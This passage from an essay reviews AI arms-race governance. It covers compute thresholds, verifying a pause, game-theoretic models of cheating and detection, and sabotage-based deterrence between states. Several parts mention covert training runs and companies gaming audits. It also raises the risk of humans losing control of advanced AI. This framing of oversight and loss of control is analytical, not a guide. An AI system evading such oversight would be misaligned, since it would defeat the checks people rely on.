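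Verification can expose secret violations, but it cannot stop a country that violates the agreement openly. To do that, the proposal relies on diplomacy and sanctions, then on unspecified other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. A country that openly left the agreement could move quickly because its chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which might make such a breakout take a decade or more, but decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

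An agreement may not need every country to join. In a later post, MIRI argued that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere. The harder requirement is agreement between the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

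Limits on compute become weaker as researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A single discovery can also reduce the requirement suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they propose it because inspectors would otherwise have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

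In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reports that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in capability, which makes the problem more urgent. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of these figures had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders can't judge a training run well without access to the developer's records.

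According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold at that level could miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another participant replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶.

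The reply is fair. Kaplan's figures undermine a threshold of 10²⁶, but MIRI's threshold is a hundred times lower and would still cover a training run of 10²⁵. His figures give more reason to doubt that any fixed threshold will last. If algorithms improve faster than the assumed threefold a year, a treaty would have to lower its limits more often or restrict research more tightly.

Inspectors could instead measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on this measure. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that developers could easily game this one and that it ignores reinforcement learning, which now adds much of a model's ability.

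Another approach is to limit all the compute that a company uses for research, including experiments. Tadepalli (2026) supports such limits, arguing in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that more compute for experiments explains much of the company's recent speed-up. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which companies log every computing job and auditors check what share of compute goes to making models more capable. In one illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen found their basic method too easy to cheat, but they think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. However, a company's logs cannot reveal an undeclared data centre, so states would still have to track the chips.

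### How long would a warning last?

Discovering a violation helps only if there is time to respond. According to a 1989 United States government study of verification for START, a treaty then being negotiated to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, collecting information was only part of the task. Officials also had to judge whether cheating mattered militarily and have countermeasures ready in time.

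Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to a joint pause in AI development. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader advances by doing its own research and absorbing the leader's ideas. It has less to absorb as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to reach the level of a leader that has stopped. The leader must discover a secret project and restart its own work within that time.

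Both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap in capability has not changed.

Gan next works out how much monitoring would deter cheating and whether the two countries would pay for it. In the main example, each country values joint restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If one country cheats and the other detects it in time to respond, the result is an open race. The expected value of cheating is therefore 3.2(1 − *p*) + *p*, where *p* is the chance of timely detection. Cheating is no better than restraint when this is at most 2.5, which requires *p* to be at least 32%.

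If inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month, the probability that they find it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that probability to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Each country loses 27*m* from monitoring, and neither will accept a loss greater than 1.5, its gain from restraint over racing. So *m* can be at most 0.056, and the response time *w* must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months, and each country would then lose more from adequate monitoring than it gains from the pause.

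The date is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Pause remains worthwhile until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

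Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan's more convincing point is that a pause becomes harder to police if compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing, the response time in the model would stop shrinking, which is an argument for limiting chip production as well as training. In Gan's main example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would require the United States and China to maintain a pause for five years, more than three times as long.

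The model makes the problem look easier than it is in two ways. It includes the expense of monitoring but leaves out the secrets that inspectors might expose. And although a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time, which is poor protection if one success could be catastrophic.

The leader's threat to restart after discovering a violation must also be credible. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than carry out the threat. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. By month 10.4, the response time has shrunk so much that the agreement is too expensive to police.

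## What influence did the papers have on AI governance?

There is little evidence that the 2009 conference paper influenced AI governance. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited it on AI-assisted surveillance and cooperation between leaders, but it is one of more than 300 works in their reference list, which gives no date or publisher for it. They generally favoured regulation, because an arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not settle on a form. Sotala worked at MIRI, the successor of Shulman's institute, so the citation is weak evidence that the paper reached anyone outside that circle.

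The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) is an essay for donors wondering whether to support work on international cooperation. It cites the 2009 paper for a side issue, the difficulty of hiding a private AI project from a government with good surveillance. It cites the race model in *Racing to the Precipice* for its central claim, that competitors skimp on safety. Neither the essay nor the survey cites the 2011 extended abstract.

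The model had much wider influence. Nick Bostrom, a co-author, included a version in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that introduced many readers to the risks of advanced AI. Bostrom added that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk replied that the teams would not share what they learned about making AI more capable either, so the net effect of secrecy is unclear. Later researchers added luck, bargaining and new payoffs to the model.

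Writers on rivalry between the United States and China have also cited it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite it when they argue that competition draws resources away from research on controlling AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites it when discussing developers who loosen restraints to stay ahead. The same work also cites a 2010 paper by Shulman on the goals that AI systems might acquire, including in a passage on officials who would rather risk losing control of AI than fall behind. Neither work cites the 2009 or 2011 text.

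The model did the most to spread Shulman's ideas, probably because other researchers could change its assumptions and work out new results. But it covers only the part of his argument about haste and safety. It leaves out the nuclear comparison, verification and enforcement, so its popularity doesn't show that anyone took those ideas from Shulman.

A paper can also closely resemble the 2011 text without any traceable debt to it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and the technology executive Wang make several of the same points, but their 52 references include nothing by Shulman, Armstrong or Bostrom. They thank Katzke for contributing to the draft, which is at most an indirect connection. Anyone who applies the history of nuclear arms control to AI is likely to reach some of these ideas independently.

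### Shulman's later views

In a two-part interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, Shulman did not support voluntary pauses by AI companies, but saw a stronger case for binding international controls once the most dangerous stage was near. This is consistent with the 2011 text, which said an outright ban would need strong evidence of near-term risk.

The help Shulman expected from AI had changed. In 2009, he expected it to search the results of wiretapping. In 2024, he put more weight on trustworthy AI advisers, and used the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a crisis in which they could have improved decisions. He also discussed how AI might help with international negotiation and auditing.

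Surveillance helps governments that already want an agreement but doubt each other's honesty. AI advisers could help earlier, while governments still disagree about whether the danger is real. If each government consults a system it built itself, and the two systems give similar estimates of the danger, neither has to take its rival's word. Each must still trust its own system, which requires progress on the same safety problems that make the race dangerous.

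AI might also check whether states keep their promises. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI inspectors that would examine the code and commands at a facility and report only whether it was creating a dangerous new model. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. It resembles the joint inspection teams that Shulman proposed in 2010, except that his involved emulated human brains.

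*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the more ambitious possibility that advanced AI could let states make binding commitments. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. They prefer verification, which doesn't change states' interests but lets each state see what the other is doing.

### Can the case for racing defeat itself?

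Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. Advocates of a race need both assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the two together make racing a mistake.

The advantage is decisive only if AI improves in a sudden leap and overcomes a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that sees this coming has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A rival that had not grasped the stakes might not attack, but then there would be no need to race it. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Good security gives a rival more reason to attack, because it cannot steal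 the technology.

If the project survives, the sudden leap leaves its developers little time to learn how to control the resulting AI. If they do control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. Shulman and Armstrong had already listed lasting totalitarian rule among the dangers of a monopoly. Katzke and Futerman treat that danger as a reason for a democracy not to want the monopoly for itself.

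They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a joint race is worth 1. Their description implies that a state gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back, although their table appears to have these values reversed. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even quite poor verification could therefore be enough.

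That encouraging figure comes from the chosen payoffs. If joint restraint were worth only 3, *q* would have to exceed 50%. A state that valued winning alone at 12 would race whatever its rival did. Shulman and Armstrong allowed for states that want the power for themselves, but Katzke and Futerman largely exclude such states by assuming that states seek only security.

They also describe a case in which a state that seeks only security would race. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers just as bad. Racing is then the smaller risk. An agreement would have to convince Washington that the chance of China building superintelligence had fallen below 10%.

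Katzke and Futerman are much more hopeful about verification than the 2011 text. They agree that states could hardly control AI in general, since its civilian and military uses look so alike. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out, because satellites could see its enormous data centres and the civilian economy would not yet depend on it. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to detect. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's training runs strengthen that concern.

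They also think states would need little enforcement, because fear of conflict might be enough to keep them to the agreement. This is less convincing, because Shulman and Armstrong worried about governments that expect to finish their projects in secret, and fear of conflict is a weak restraint on them.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's AI project threatens all the others, because the state could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate the rest. Shulman and Armstrong had used almost the same reasoning to show why states would gain from an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect rivals to disable the project, and expect the threat of this to deter states from attempting it.

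"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter one another because each could retaliate. A rival could begin with espionage, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. Missile strikes would come later. The argument assumes that attack is much easier than defence. An underground data centre, for example, might take three to five times as long to build, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.

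Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrence already exists. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. But they still want rivals to cooperate by agreeing on what each level of sabotage means, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks ordinary AI services by mistake.

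They also don't want the stand-off to last forever. Ideally, it would end in a slow intelligence explosion under international supervision, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. This is very close to the controlled development that Shulman and Armstrong preferred to a ban. The two texts differ mainly on what would lead states to accept it.

Timing is a serious problem for deterrence by sabotage. A government can recognise a nuclear attack, but it may not know how close a rival is to an intelligence explosion. It may start a conflict over a harmless project if it acts early, or be too late if it waits for proof. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and doubts that either superpower would go to war with the other over research that looked harmless. A visible intelligence explosion might make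 one willing to attack, but would leave it very little time to do so.

Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They say that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that calculations put the real risk below that. They want AI developers to apply a similar standard. A 10% chance of losing control would be about 33,000 times Compton's limit. The story shows how cautious one scientist was willing to be, but nobody had to give up the bomb to respect his limit, because the calculated risk was already below it.

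### Sharing safety research

The October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" starts from the possibility that a lead in AI would bring dominance, and adds that unsafe AI is faster and easier to build than safe AI. A race could go wrong for the United States in three ways: China might win it, it might lead to war, or humans might lose control of AI. The paper concludes that Washington should work on AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race.

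Shulman and Armstrong covered the danger of an accident and the fear of a rival's victory. The newer paper focuses more on how a race could cause a war before anyone builds superintelligence. Governments might let AI make nuclear decisions to save time in a crisis. They might also misjudge the balance of power, since AI is harder to count than missiles. A race would also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

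The paper's most useful addition to the 2011 argument is a form of cooperation that doesn't require inspectors. No state benefits if its rival loses control of an AI system, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But shared research would not slow the race. Methods that make AI more reliable may also make it more useful to an army, and governments would probably be reluctant to share those that do.

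### Does talk of a race encourage one?

Warning about an arms race may help to start one. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk took up this worry after a friend of the writer suggested that governments would begin racing sooner if they took the idea seriously. The essay quotes David Chalmers's account of a discussion at West Point, the US Army's academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the military would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

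By 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* had made the more specific complaint that Americans often speak as if China were already racing to superintelligence, though China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly show this. The technology industry does much of the lobbying behind this story. Washington's own conduct is inconsistent, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls on powerful chips. But China may decide it has to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

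The Center on Long-Term Risk thought that silence would achieve little. Films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar, and governments cannot design restrictions on a technology they don't understand. Governments that considered the problem decades in advance would also have time to negotiate. This last argument is much weaker now, because it assumed that powerful AI was far away and that most research would be public.

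The danger is still worth discussing early. Goertzel and Pitt, advocates of open-source AI whose views Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, thought governments might regulate AI only after an achievement as striking as Sputnik. If so, human-level AI might arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty.

The criticism is strongest against claims that a particular country is already racing, since these may be false and can provoke the behaviour they describe. Shulman and Armstrong's argument was only conditional, but readers can accept the winner-take-all part and ignore the case for an agreement. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to be the first to develop human-level AI.

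### From states to companies

In the 2011 text, governments run the decisive projects, but today companies run them, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe several of these company projects as "AI Manhattan Projects". The economist James Miller had anticipated a race between companies as well as nations. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he expected developers to take more risks as their number grew, because each would think somebody else would take the risk anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggested that a race between governments could be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate.

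In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Pachocki would base these limits on pretraining loss. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Two years earlier, Katzke and Futerman had cited an article by Altman as an example of the view that a coalition of democracies should develop superintelligence first.

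Companies know their own systems well and can agree on limits faster than diplomats can negotiate a treaty. But they cannot bind a secret military project or a foreign competitor that refuses to join, and a company that keeps to the limits may lose business to one that doesn't. Governments could remove part of that disadvantage by making the limits domestic law. They would still need an international agreement to cover developers abroad, and in 2024 Shulman also saw the stronger case for action at that level.
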